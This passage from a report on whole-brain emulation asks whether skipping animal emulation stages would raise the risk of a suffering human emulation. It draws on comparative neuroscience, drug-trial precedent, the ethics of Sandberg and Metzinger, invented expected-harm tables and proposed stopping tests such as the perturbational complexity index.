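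A mouse-tested pipeline would see this network in a human scan if its software could find the synapses. The trouble is that the mouse tests would have said little about whether it could. Suppose the software finds 95% of most connections but only half of those between inhibitory neurons. With invented shares, these might be 1% of all connections in a mouse and 10% in a human:

| Brain | Share of connections between inhibitory neurons | Overall recall |
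|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1% | 94.6% |
| Human | 10% | 90.5% |

The software scores close to its ceiling of 95% in mice, but in a human brain it would lose half of a network whose function nobody yet understands. Scoring each kind of connection separately would reveal the problem in mice if the sample contained enough of the network's connections, which are rare there.

Human neurons are also more spread out. *Of mice and men* compares model networks built from published cell densities. Layers 2 and 3 are 1,070 micrometres thick in the human network and 235 in the mouse network, but a column of the same width contains 15,124 neurons in the human network and 17,101 in the mouse network. Each human neuron therefore has about five times as much space. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that the dendrites of a neuron in these layers have an average total length of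 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 in rodents. Longer branches give tracing software more chances to fail, but a broken branch leaves a loose end that a person can find, whereas a wrong number of ion channels leaves no such sign.

### What mouse and human cortex share

Mice are still relevant despite these differences. Their similarities to humans are remarkable, given that the last common ancestor of the two species lived at least 65 million years ago and human cortex has over a thousand times as many neurons. Loomba and colleagues estimate that an excitatory neuron receives about 12,000 synaptic inputs in mice and 15,000 in humans, only a quarter more.

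Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, found that cell types, the electrical properties of the main excitatory neurons, and their organisation into circuits are remarkably consistent across mammals. Wong, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing mouse and human brains*, describe certain circuits involving inhibitory neurons as strikingly similar in mice and humans. This fits with Loomba and colleagues' results, because the circuits could follow the same plan in both species even though one kind of connection is much more common in humans.

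Some of the differences between rat and human dendrites also share a cause, which is that human dendrites are longer. In the recordings by Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues, a steady voltage travelling towards the cell body lost half its size over roughly 450 micrometres in both species, so signals from the far end of a human dendrite arrive weaker mainly because they travel further. When the researchers used electrodes to isolate the rat cell body from its dendrites, the rat's dendritic spikes became more like the human ones. A model with the right mechanisms could therefore be accurate for both species, with human parameter values used for the human brain. Emulating rodents would be a good way to test those mechanisms.

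The human values can be measured without an emulation, as Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues did using living slices of human brain tissue. Measuring such slices is a better way to correct wrong parameters than emulating a second or third species, at least for the parts of the brain that surgeons remove.

### Would primates close the gap?

Emulating a macaque would close some of the gap between mice and humans. Macaques share humans' larger population of inhibitory neurons, so emulating one would test the software on a network that a mouse emulation would barely test. Hodge and colleagues concluded that the differences between mice and humans were large enough to make similar studies of primates necessary. *Comparative cellular analysis of motor cortex in human, marmoset and mouse* (2021), one such study, again found a shared molecular basis for cell types, along with adaptations in each species.

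Macaques and marmosets, however, followed the same ion channel rule as the other seven species, and humans did not, so a team that took its channel densities from monkeys would still have the wrong values for people. MIT News reports that the researchers want to study primates more closely related to humans, which might show when the change happened. Even if chimpanzees have human-like channels, emulating one would raise ethical problems close to those of emulating a person.

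Macaque recordings may be more useful than a macaque emulation. Fişek and Häusser suggest recording from dendrites in living primates, because similar experiments in people face practical and ethical obstacles. These recordings would show what dendrites do in human-like circuits during behaviour, which can't be studied in brain slices.

### TGN1412 and the rules for human trials

Medicine has long required some evidence from animals before risky experiments on people. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors, says researchers should base human experiments on animal results and knowledge of the disease. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki calls for adequate laboratory work and, where appropriate, animal experiments. Neither specifies which species to use or what to do when animal results predict human results poorly.

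The antibody TGN1412 shows that a drug can seem safe in animals and still seriously harm people. Its developers tested it on monkeys, which tolerated far higher doses than the one planned for people. In 2006, six volunteers in London were given the antibody. All six survived, but they became critically ill within hours as their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory signals.

An animal test can be accurate for the animal and still give people false confidence about humans. The part of the target protein that the drug binds looked the same in monkeys and humans, so the monkey tests seemed trustworthy. Immunologists later found that one group of immune cells carries the protein in humans but loses it in macaques. The serotonin receptors are similar, in that both species have the genes but use them in different cells.

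Using human cells didn't guarantee a better test. Early tests that mixed the antibody with human blood cells in solution produced little response. Scientists saw the dangerous reaction later, when they fixed the antibody to a surface. A slice of human brain tissue could mislead an emulation team in the same way if the team never tested it under the conditions that reveal the fault.

### When regulators accept a simulation

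The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is moving away from some animal tests. Its April 2025 roadmap proposes replacing some animal studies with human cells, lab-grown tissue and computer models, starting with antibodies, TGN1412's drug class. In December 2025 the agency proposed letting developers shorten or drop long monkey studies for certain antibodies. Supporters of the direct route could fairly cite this as a precedent for preferring human evidence to animal evidence.

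Regulators accept a simulation as evidence for a stated question. For medical devices, the FDA asks developers to define what the model is for, how much a decision depends on it, and what would happen if the model were wrong. The developers then verify the code, compare the model with real measurements and report its uncertainty. The more a decision depends on the model, and the worse the possible harm, the more evidence the developers need.

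In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal trials of software that controls insulin pumps. The simulator had a narrow purpose, and its makers could compare it with blood sugar measurements from patients. Software that passed in the simulator still had to go through human trials.

A human emulation would do badly by these standards. It would be meant to reproduce almost everything a brain does, so no short list of measurements could cover it. Because a mistake could seriously harm someone, regulators would want the most evidence for the decision to run it, but on the direct route that decision would depend almost entirely on untested models.

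The comparison also fails at a more basic level. A faulty diabetes simulator produces wrong results about a patient but can't itself suffer, whereas a faulty brain emulation might. And when the FDA replaces an animal test, it can draw on records of earlier drugs tested in both animals and people, which show how often the animal results were misleading. Brain emulation has no such record, and can't have one until somebody has emulated both animals and humans.

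### Faults that animal stages catch, miss and hide

A missed fault leaves the team about as uncertain as it was before the animal stage. A hidden fault is worse, because success in animals makes the team more confident that the fault isn't there.

| Fault | What a mouse stage does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The software loses long axons | Catches it | Mouse axons are long enough to expose the problem |
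| The model lacks a signal that mice also use | Catches it, if the tests depend on the signal | The emulation responds differently from the mouse |
| The table gives human neurons too many ion channels | Misses it | The table is right for mice |
| The model uses a rodent learning rule | Misses it | The rule is right for mice |
| The software overlooks connections between inhibitory neurons | Hides it | The mouse has too few to affect the score |
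| The model divides dendrites too coarsely | May hide it | Shorter dendrites might not need the detail |
| Two errors cancel out in mice | Hides it | The emulation works for the wrong reason |

The last fault could easily arise from ordinary tuning. Suppose the software misses a third of the inhibitory synapses in every mouse. The team notices that its emulations are too excitable and multiplies the strength of the remaining inhibitory synapses by 1.5. Total inhibition is now correct (2/3 × 1.5 = 1), and the emulated mice behave normally. If the software misses half of the inhibitory synapses in a human scan, the same correction gives the emulated person only three quarters of normal inhibition (1/2 × 1.5 = 0.75). The team could miss the error because its fifty mouse emulations had behaved normally.

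Teams could look for faults like this by applying a finished mouse pipeline to other species without changing it. If it worked on rats and ferrets, that would be much better evidence that a human attempt would work than three separately tuned successes. If it needed new settings for every species, the team should expect it to need new settings for humans too, and would have to find them without a human emulation to tune. Even if every transfer between animals worked, the human attempt could still fail, as the ion channels show.

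It would also help to record whether each value in a human model came from the person's own scan, other people's tissue, or an animal. The team could then simulate small pieces of tissue, vary the values that didn't come from the scan within plausible ranges, and see which ones changed the activity most. Those would be the values to measure in human brain slices before anyone ran an emulation of the whole brain.

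## Would skipping animals make a suffering human emulation more likely?

Whether skipping animals makes suffering more likely depends on which faults would reach the first human emulation and what, if anything, they would make the emulated person feel. For example, a person with three quarters of normal neural inhibition might have seizures, feel frightened all day or never become conscious.

### Can a running model feel anything?

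Anyone who worries about suffering emulations assumes that a computer model can feel. People usually base this assumption on functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what the parts of a brain do rather than what they are made of. If a model's parts affect one another as a person's neurons do, a functionalist would expect the model to be in pain whenever the person would be.

The main reason to doubt that a human emulation could suffer is that consciousness may depend on what the brain is made of. The physicist Kent (2019) points out in *Replication Ethics* that a working human emulation needn't be conscious if functionalism is false. Neurons exchange real chemicals and produce real electric fields, while a computer only calculates numbers that describe them. Simulated pain might not hurt, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anything wet. Functionalists can reply that a simulated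 calculator really does add, but nobody knows whether pain is like addition in this respect.

If no computer can feel, the only victims on any route are the living animals that researchers operate on, record from and kill, and most of those animals are used on the route through animal emulations. Doubt about whether computers can feel is therefore a reason to worry less about all emulations, but it applies equally to human and mouse emulations, so it isn't a reason to prefer emulating a human.

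### How a fault could hurt

Too little inhibition is the fault with the best evidence. The software that traced the Harvard and Google sample missed far more inhibitory synapses than excitatory ones, and a model with that imbalance would tend towards seizures. People usually lose consciousness when a seizure spreads through the whole cortex, but one that stays in part of the temporal lobe can leave them awake and terrified for no reason. A smaller fault could therefore cause more suffering than a larger one.

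Real seizures usually end within minutes, partly because intense firing changes the neurons' chemistry in ways that quiet them. Linssen and Koene mention cell metabolism among the processes that modellers might not consider relevant, or whose effects on behaviour might be very hard to detect without specific tests. If a model left out the chemistry that ends a seizure, an emulated seizure might continue.

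Missing neuromodulators could cause suffering that looks like calm. In 1982, several people in California injected a badly made synthetic opioid that destroyed many of their dopamine-producing neurons. They could hardly move or speak, but they were awake and aware. An emulation without working dopamine might also sit still, and its builders might mistake its stillness for contentment. Smaller errors could matter too. Linssen and Koene note that a common variant of the gene for one enzyme that breaks down dopamine is associated with better working memory.

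Memory loss would cause distress when the emulated person failed to recognise a daughter or learned that twenty years were missing, though the loss doesn't hurt in itself. If the emulation also couldn't form new memories, it might learn of the loss every morning as if for the first time.

Body signals can go wrong even if the model of the brain is perfect. A living brain constantly receives signals from the heart, lungs, gut and skin, whereas an emulation receives whatever its programmers supply. Many people who lose a limb go on to feel pain in it, and errors in simulated breathing could be worse. Some brainstem cells respond to carbon dioxide, and too much of it makes people feel that they are suffocating. If a programmer fixed the simulated carbon dioxide level too high, the emulation would gasp for air without lowering it, and the feeling might last until someone found the mistake.

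Pain circuits could also become active without a painful stimulus. After a stroke in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, some people develop burning pain in an uninjured arm or leg. A pipeline that set the firing thresholds of certain neurons too low might have a similar effect. Unlike doctors, the builders could read the activity of every neuron, but they would have to know which patterns indicate pain, and the brain has no single pain centre to check.

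| Fault | Would an animal stage expose it? | Would a living human slice? | Would synthetic tissue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little inhibition | Probably, unless it affects connections that are rare in animals | Probably, if the team can rule out the patient's epilepsy | Yes, if the score counts inhibitory synapses separately |
| Missing neuromodulators | Yes, if a whole system is missing; no, if receptors are on the wrong human cells | Partly: it shows how neurons respond to a dose, but not what dose the brain releases | Only if its makers included them |
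| Lost memories | Yes, if researchers trained the animal first | No | Only in small circuits with a known memory |
| Wrong body signals | Some, but a human body model would be new | No | No |
| Pain without a cause | Possibly, if the virtual animal can flinch or limp | Unlikely, because surgeons rarely remove the regions involved | It might reveal wrong thresholds, but not pain |

Tests on slices and synthetic tissue are good at detecting missing inhibition, probably the most likely of these faults. They are nearly useless for detecting wrong body signals and pain without a cause, which would be among the most unpleasant faults.

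Many faults would leave an emulation with no experience at all. If its neurons fall silent, all fire together or settle into the slow rhythm of deep sleep, it probably feels nothing. Early attempts at a complicated brain may well fail in these ways. A model can suffer only if it works well enough to feel something but has faults that make the experience painful, so the risk comes from versions that nearly work.

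The strongest reason to think that skipping animals would put more people at risk is that the team would be fixing its mistakes on human emulations. A team that starts with a human and gets a silent model will correct some mistakes and run the model again, and sooner or later it will have a half-working version of a person rather than of a mouse. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes a prediction that experiments in altering emulations would leave most of them cognitively impaired or mentally ill. That is only a prediction, and it concerns deliberate changes, but accidental changes are unlikely to do less harm.

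### Sandberg's principle

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014), who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, proposes a principle of analogy for people who don't know whether emulations can feel. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he thinks it is best to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and to treat it accordingly. Someone who thinks emulations probably feel nothing can still follow this principle, because it is a rule about how to behave.

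For animals, it means that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

Leaving out the pain system would make the animal stages kinder but also worse tests. A team that left it out of every emulated mouse could not discover that its pipeline makes pain circuits fire without a cause, and the first emulation with those circuits switched on might be human. The team could instead run the pain circuits by themselves, check that they stay inactive when nothing should trigger them, and only then connect them to the rest of the mouse. Painkillers wouldn't necessarily prevent panic or confusion.

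The principle also needs adjusting for faulty emulations, which don't have the same mental properties as the original. A healthy mouse isn't in constant pain, so a laboratory that cared for a broken emulation as it would for a healthy mouse could leave it in agony. A mouse with equivalent brain damage would be a better comparison.

For early human emulations, the principle creates a duty of care that could last a long time. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed scans might produce brain-damaged emulations who would need care. He reasons that if it is unethical for doctors to let a patient die, it is also unethical for a laboratory to switch off an emulation in the same condition. BioEdge quotes his worry that this could leave many emulated "patients" who use a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. A laboratory that might delete a failed mouse emulation the same day might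 feel obliged to keep a failed human one running for years, unless it had agreed on stopping rules beforehand.

### Metzinger's moratorium

The philosopher Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, thinks that for now nobody should attempt anything of this kind. He wants a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks creating them. His argument goes roughly like this:

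1. Nobody should risk increasing the amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons.
2. Conscious machines might suffer, and there could eventually be far more of them than people. The increase could be enormous and irreversible.
3. Science has no good theory of consciousness, and no good theory of suffering that applies to anything other than biological brains, so nobody can calculate the risk.
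4. It is unethical to run a risk of this size that nobody can calculate.

Metzinger would use the time to study suffering, and the results might end the ban early or extend it beyond 2050. He starts by proposing four conditions that any system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that the suffering feels like its own. It must be able to have experiences it would rather avoid. And some of its states must be "transparent", meaning that it experiences them as real and doesn't recognise them as its own representations. Metzinger argues that engineers can prevent suffering by blocking any one of these conditions.

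An accurate human emulation would presumably meet all four conditions if it were conscious, while a brain slice almost certainly wouldn't. A fly may well lack a conscious model of itself, in which case it would be much better to make mistakes on flies than on mice. But Metzinger also holds that all sentient beings have moral standing, and *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) notes that sentience doesn't necessarily require a self-model, so an emulated fly that couldn't suffer might still have moral standing.

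Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, replies that the argument rests on a category error. He says Metzinger attributes a property of living animals to imaginary machines, then demands real action on that basis. Krzanowski does agree with a general warning against uncontrolled AI development.

The objection is weak, at least for brain emulation. Krzanowski reads Metzinger as holding that every conscious machine would suffer, but Metzinger's conditions allow for conscious machines that can't suffer, and his argument requires only a serious possibility of suffering. That possibility is more serious for an emulation than for an arbitrary hypothetical machine, because an emulation would copy the brain of someone who certainly could suffer. Regulators also often restrict things that haven't yet caused harm, such as drugs that nobody has taken.

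Sandberg told Live Science that reasoning alone probably can't settle whether software can suffer, and that people will have to build emulations and ask them. If he is right, a ban that stays in place until a theory settles the question could last forever. Metzinger sees a related danger, that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to cause it.

But asking an emulation would settle less than Sandberg hopes. An accurate emulation would say "that hurts" whenever the original person would have, whether or not it felt anything, because it would reproduce whatever made the person say so. Its answer would be much more useful for treating it than for deciding whether it feels anything. Neither the theory nor the experiment looks likely to settle that question soon, so anyone deciding before then will have to guess.

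### Comparing the expected harm

Guesses can't refute Metzinger's claim that nobody can calculate the risk, but multiplying them together shows which ones matter. For each stage:

expected harm = failed runs × chance that a failed run feels anything × days it lasts × severity

A severity of 1 means severe suffering in a person, and the smaller numbers for animals reflect both how much they might suffer and how much weight their suffering is given. Days are counted as the emulation experiences them, so a computer running a hundred times faster than life could fit a hundred days of pain into one calendar day. Gizmodo's article on Sandberg's work includes the question of whether an emulation has a right to live in real time.

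All the inputs are invented. The chances that a human run fails come from the invented calculation with twenty assumptions, and human runs are assumed to last longer because people might hesitate to switch off a person.

| Stage | Expected failed runs | Chance of feeling anything | Days | Severity | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated flies | 1,000 | 5% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Emulated mice | 100 | 50% | 1 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
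| Emulated large mammals | 10 | 50% | 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| One human run with no earlier tests | 0.64 | 50% | 10 | 1 | 3.2 |
| One human run after animal stages | 0.33 | 50% | 10 | 1 | 1.7 |
| One human run after slices and synthetic tissue | 0.33 | 50% | 10 | 1 | 1.7 |

With these numbers, skipping animals and testing nothing else roughly doubles the expected suffering of the human emulation. But total expected suffering is higher if the team emulates animals first (8.7 compared with 3.2), because the animal stages add 7.0. This counts against the argument that the animal stages are justified because they prevent suffering. Using slices and synthetic tissue gives the lowest total, 1.7.

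Other assumptions change the order:

| What changes | Straight to a human, no tests | Animals first | Slices and synthetic tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| A tenth as many failed mice and large mammals | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| The team keeps trying until a human emulation works | 8.9 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| Faults that only a whole brain can reveal do ten times as much harm | 13.4 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
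| Failures without earlier tests are mostly too broken to feel (20% feel something, against 80% after tests) | 1.3 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Someone runs 100 copies of the human model | 320 | 172 | 165 |
| 100 copies, and success in animals doubles the time before anyone notices a fault | 320 | 337 | 165 |

Whether the animal stages are worthwhile depends heavily on how many mammal emulations fail, because mice and larger mammals account for 6.5 of the 7.0 units of animal harm. If a team found most of its mistakes in flies, the animal stages could be worthwhile even for a single human run. Emulating animals first would also be better than going straight to a human without tests if animal suffering counted for less than about a fifth of what the first table assumes.

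Slices lose their advantage over animals if the faults they can't detect are the most harmful ones. That is plausible, because neuromodulators and sleep involve the whole brain. The advantage also depends on slices and synthetic tissue covering as many of the assumptions as animals do. If they covered only eleven out of twenty, the harm from one human run would rise from 1.7 to 2.2.

Emulating flies could replace some of the testing lost by skipping other animals. If a team used slices and synthetic tissue, then emulated flies to test three of the five assumptions about whole brains, the expected harm from one human run would be about 1.7 units including the flies, roughly the same as without them. With 100 copies of the human model, it would be about 124 units instead of 165. But flies may be too different from people to test three of the assumptions, and if their suffering deserved ten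 times the weight, they would add 5 units instead of 0.5.

Untested models might be too broken to feel anything. That would favour going straight to a human only if the team gave up after the first failure. If the team kept repairing the model, later versions would be more likely to feel something, and each would be a version of the same person.

Emulating animals first could create false confidence that cancels its benefit to humans. In the first table, animal stages roughly halve the chance that the human run fails. But if people ignored the first signs of trouble because fifty emulated mice had been healthy, and so let a faulty human emulation run for 20 days instead of 10, the expected human suffering would be slightly higher than with no animal stages.

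### Copying a flawed human model

Copying affects the figures most. In the first table, animal stages add 7.0 units of harm and save about 1.55 for each human run, so they reduce total harm when there are five or more copies. Kent expects scanning one brain and copying the software to be cheaper than scanning many brains. The cost difference could be huge, because a copy needs only storage and computing time.

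A company with a promising emulation would therefore have good reasons to copy it before observing it for long. A seizure would probably show up before the copying, but bad sleep or a despair that grew over several months might not, and then every copy would have the problem.

Copying could introduce new faults as well. Linssen and Koene expect competing operators to look for the best accuracy at the lowest cost. An operator could double the simulation's time step, which roughly halves the computation, or store each synapse's strength with fewer bits to save memory. An emulation that was well on the laboratory's computer might become ill on a cheaper one, and testing the original wouldn't reveal this.

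Kent asks whether running exactly the same conscious life many times is worth many lives or only one. He is writing about lives worth living, but the question also applies to suffering. If exact repeats count once, a hundred identical runs of a suffering person are no worse than one, and animal stages again cause more suffering than they prevent.

This would rarely matter in practice. Kent's copies run on isolated computers with identical surroundings and identical random numbers. Copies that did different jobs or talked to different people would soon have different experiences, and it is hard to see why the suffering of one should make another's count for less.

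### A ban that covers only animals

A law that banned animal emulations and allowed human ones would remove the 7.0 units of animal harm. The expected harm from a human run could stay at 1.7 if laboratories used slices and synthetic tissue instead, but it would rise to 3.2 if they ran no other tests.

Suppose each team keeps trying until it has a working human emulation, and each attempt has the same chance of success. Without animal stages, a team can expect about 1.8 failed human emulations, compared with 0.5 with them. The ban would prevent 1,110 failed animal emulations and cause about 1.3 extra failed human ones. Some people might accept that trade if each failed emulation stayed on one computer and ended quickly, but probably not if anyone could copy it.

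Sandberg's principle doesn't support such a ban on animal emulations, since he considers a suffering human emulation as bad as a suffering human. The ban might still protect people for a while, because teams might take longer to build anything that could run as a person without emulating animals first. But they might instead move to a country that allowed the animal work.

A general moratorium could have a similar effect by accident. If governments adopted Metzinger's ban and let it expire in 2050, then by the Allen Institute's estimates it could block most of the animal stages and end around when a human attempt became possible. The first team to attempt a human emulation would have no record of failures in animals to learn from, and it might be in a hurry.

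A ban on emulating animals would do less damage if it covered only vertebrates and required tests on human tissue before anyone ran a human emulation. Laboratories could still emulate a fly's whole brain and test whether the emulation sleeps, learns and controls a body, but this would not show whether the method works on a mammal's brain.

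## Could a first human run be stopped before serious harm?

If nobody has emulated an animal, the first complete emulation to wake up will be a person. The team would still have some control that doctors in a drug trial lack. It could read the activity of every neuron, halt the model between steps, and run it slowly. At the Fudan model's speeds, ten seconds of an emulated person's life would take 11 to 20 minutes, and software could check each step before computing the next.

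This control works well against faults that quickly show up in the neurons, such as seizures, but does little against faults that nobody knows how to recognise or that take weeks to appear.

### A possible order

The order in this table is this report's own and does not come from a published protocol. It combines Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria, the tests Linssen and Koene suggest, and research on sleep and anaesthesia.

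| What the team runs | What it measures | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| One region at a time | Firing rates and responses to stimulation, compared with living slices where they exist | Silence, runaway firing or responses unlike those of living tissue |
| Several joined regions, with anaesthesia-like settings | Whether signals reach the right places at the right times | A seizure, or a response like that of a waking brain |
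| The whole brain in deep sleep or anaesthesia | Slow waves, control of breathing and responses to simulated pulses | A seizure, or signs that any region is waking |
| The whole brain awake for seconds | Activity linked to pain and fear, body signals and a one-word answer | Signs of pain, panic or suffocation, or a request to stop |
| The whole brain awake for minutes, then hours, then days | Thinking, memory, mood and sleep | A request to stop, worsening scores or distress above an agreed limit |

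Isolated regions are the safest place to look for missing inhibition. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (Destexhe, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer model of a cortical slice whose response to a pulse was most complex when fast inhibition was near its normal strength. Weaker inhibition made the neurons fire too much in unison, and stronger inhibition kept the signal from spreading. A team could stimulate an emulated region, strengthen its inhibition, and stimulate it again. If the second response was more complex, the scan had probably missed some inhibitory synapses. The team would need to try this on living human slices first, because the best level of inhibition may differ between regions.

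People who have had most of one hemisphere removed are still conscious, so joining emulated regions risks producing a conscious emulation even if it covers only half the brain. Since nobody knows how many regions consciousness requires, the team should use anaesthesia-like settings from the first time it joins large ones.

### Keeping the whole brain asleep

Deep sleep would meet criterion 3, species-typical activity, without the emulation being awake. Researchers already know how to simulate sleep in coarse brain models. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes how Sacha and colleagues simulated the effects of the anaesthetic propofol in a whole-brain model. They increased adaptation, which makes excitatory neurons fire less after they have been active, from 5 to 30 picoamperes, and lengthened the time constant of inhibitory signals from 5 to 7 milliseconds.

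In that model, one set of equations represents a whole brain region. An emulation would need similar changes in billions of separate neurons, and if the pipeline had modelled their receptors incorrectly, the simulated anaesthetic might not work.

People can also feel things while asleep. They dream, and Destexhe and colleagues report that some regions can remain functionally awake while the rest of the brain sleeps. Deep anaesthesia would be a better target than sleep, and the team would have to check every region rather than an average across the brain.

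Before the scan, the donor could spend several nights in a sleep laboratory to have their brain waves recorded. If the donor needed surgery for some other reason, doctors could also record their brain waves under anaesthesia. The team could then compare the emulation's simulated brain waves with these recordings. This would be one of the few ways to test an individual emulation without waking it.

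If no animals had been emulated first, nobody would know which abnormalities in a sleeping emulation predict distress once it wakes. A team that had already woken fifty emulated rats could check which signs in their sleep came before problems. Without that record, a team would have to rely on what doctors know about sleep in living patients, whose brains don't have scanning errors.

### The perturbational complexity index

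To check that the model is unconscious, the team needs a measure that doesn't depend on behaviour. The best-tested candidate is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), developed for people who may be unable to respond. It works roughly like this:

1. A magnetic coil on the scalp sends a series of brief pulses into the cortex, usually more than 150, while electrodes record the brain's electrical response.
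2. Software averages the responses, estimates where in the cortex they came from and discards activity that could be chance.
3. The software puts the rest in a grid, with a row for each place and a column for each moment in the first 300 milliseconds. It writes 1 where a place is responding and 0 where it isn't.
4. A compression algorithm counts the distinct patterns needed to build up the grid.
5. The software adjusts the count for the size of the grid and the share of 1s.

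If the grid has *L* cells, a share *p* of which are 1s, and the algorithm finds *c* patterns, then PCI = *c* × log<sub>2</sub>(*L*) / (*L* × *H*), where *H* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*). The algorithm finds only three patterns in the sequence 0101010101010101 (a 0, a 1 and a repeat of what came before), but six in the equally long sequence 0001101001000101.

*'Consciousnessoids'*, an article on lab-grown brain tissue, explains that PCI is high only when the pulse reaches many areas and they react differently. PCI is low if the response stays in one place or spreads everywhere in the same form.

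Researchers validated PCI on 150 people who were either healthy or brain-injured but able to communicate. A cutoff of 0.31 separated conscious from unconscious states almost perfectly. The conscious states included dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, in which people can have experiences while cut off from their surroundings.

PCI also works fairly well in patients whose state is harder to judge. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, tested 24 people with severe brain injuries in Moscow. Of the 12 who showed minimal signs of consciousness, 11 scored above the cutoff, as did four of the 11 who showed only reflexes. The researchers followed three of those four for six months, and one began to show signs of consciousness.

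A conscious emulation might score below the cutoff, as the patient who showed signs of consciousness did, because a faulty emulation may resemble an injured brain more than a healthy sleeping one. The patient's low score might have come from stimulating too few sites. Sinitsyn and colleagues could stimulate only one site in half of their patients because of injuries and tiredness, but a team could stimulate thousands of sites in an emulation.

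A high PCI score doesn't show what an experience is like. Someone in agony and someone enjoying a concert could both score well above 0.31. PCI could therefore help to keep an emulation asleep, but it couldn't show that leaving one awake was safe.

### Why PCI is disputed for computer models

PCI is easy to calculate for a model, but people disagree about what the result means. *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics* (2025) calculates PCI for simulated human brains, using the model's activity directly instead of estimating activity from scalp electrodes.

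One problem is that existing models already behave like conscious brains on this measure. In simulations by Sacha and colleagues, PCI was higher in the wake-like state than in the states that imitated sleep and anaesthesia, though hardly anyone thinks these models are conscious. Researchers have also raised the complexity of responses in slices of cortex by adding chemicals that promote waking. Destexhe and colleagues say that adapted versions of PCI "cannot infer consciousness directly", though they help show what a network is doing.

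A model can also give a PCI that is too low for a state in which people are conscious. When Sacha and colleagues simulated drugs that block NMDA receptors, as ketamine does, they found lower PCI than in the wake-like state. But people under ketamine can have vivid experiences, and their PCI stays above the cutoff for consciousness. A team that used ketamine-like settings to keep an emulation unconscious could unknowingly leave it conscious.

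The other problem is theoretical. PCI drew on integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a unified whole. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch use it to argue that even a detailed simulation of a conscious brain wouldn't be conscious. They think consciousness depends on how the computer's physical parts affect one another, and they suspect that ordinary chips break up into many tiny systems with very little integration. On this view, the team would have to disturb the hardware rather than send a pulse into the simulated neurons. *Beyond mimicry*, a proposal for testing artificial systems, suggests doing this by flipping bits.

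The "unfolding argument" is an objection to integrated information theory. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) illustrates it with two simple digital circuits, one with feedback and one without. The theory treats them differently, although no test of what they do could tell them apart. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) gives the functionalist reply that calling something a simulation doesn't show that it lacks consciousness. PCI results can't settle this dispute, since *Integrated information theory* (2026) finds them equally compatible with weaker versions of the theory and arguably with its rivals.

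The dispute matters less than it seems for deciding when to stop a run. If no computer model can be conscious, a misleading PCI does no harm. If a model is conscious whenever the original brain would be, a response like that seen under deep anaesthesia is some reassurance. The risk is that a model can be conscious in a way that PCI doesn't track.

The team could reduce this risk by comparing the whole pattern of the response with the donor's own, recorded awake and asleep before the scan. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reports that PCI collapses in living rats under anaesthesia, so researchers could test this approach by checking whether an emulated rat gave the same readings as the rat it came from.

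### The first seconds awake

The team would have to wake the emulation at some point, because they can't find out while it sleeps whether the person recognises a friend or feels pain in a healthy arm. Waking it for ten seconds and then pausing it would limit the harm from anything that went wrong immediately, such as a feeling of suffocation.

In the invented comparison, one human run with no earlier tests had an expected harm of 3.2 units, assuming that a faulty run lasted ten days. If the team noticed every fault and stopped the run within ten minutes, the figure would fall to about 0.002. If the team missed a fifth of the faults for the full ten days, it would be about 0.6. Nearly all of that harm would come from the missed faults, so reacting faster to the others would hardly reduce it.

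Short runs are likely to miss slow or occasional faults. Suppose an emulated person has one panic attack a day on average, at random times. Ten runs of ten seconds would have only about a 0.1% chance of including the start of an attack. For a 95% chance of seeing an attack, the team would have to run the emulation through three emulated days of normal waking and sleep, which would take 195 real days at the faster Fudan speed. Depression might take much longer to notice.

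### Linssen and Koene's tests

Linssen and Koene propose a large set of tests for judging how closely an emulation matches its original. Some examine the network itself:

- how often neurons fire, and how the intervals between their spikes vary
- how strongly the firing of different neurons is correlated
- whether particular patterns of spikes repeat
- how synchronised the neurons are
- how complex the network's response is to a stimulus.

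Many of these tests would work on a sleeping emulation. But in general, nobody can yet tell what spikes mean, so a network with normal statistics might still contain the wrong memories. Linssen and Koene therefore add tests of thought and behaviour, most of which are already used with patients or volunteers.

| Test | What the person has to do | A fault it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| N-back | Say when a letter matches the one shown *N* steps earlier | Poor working memory |
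| Delayed matching to sample | Recognise a figure after a delay | Memories that fade too quickly |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | Work out a rule from feedback, then notice that it has changed | Difficulty changing strategy |
| Stroop test | Name the colour of the ink when the word spells another colour | Poor control of attention |
| Rey–Osterrieth Complex Figure | Redraw a complicated figure from memory | Problems with vision, memory or movement |
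| Personal questions | Recall particular events from the original's life | Lost or altered memories |

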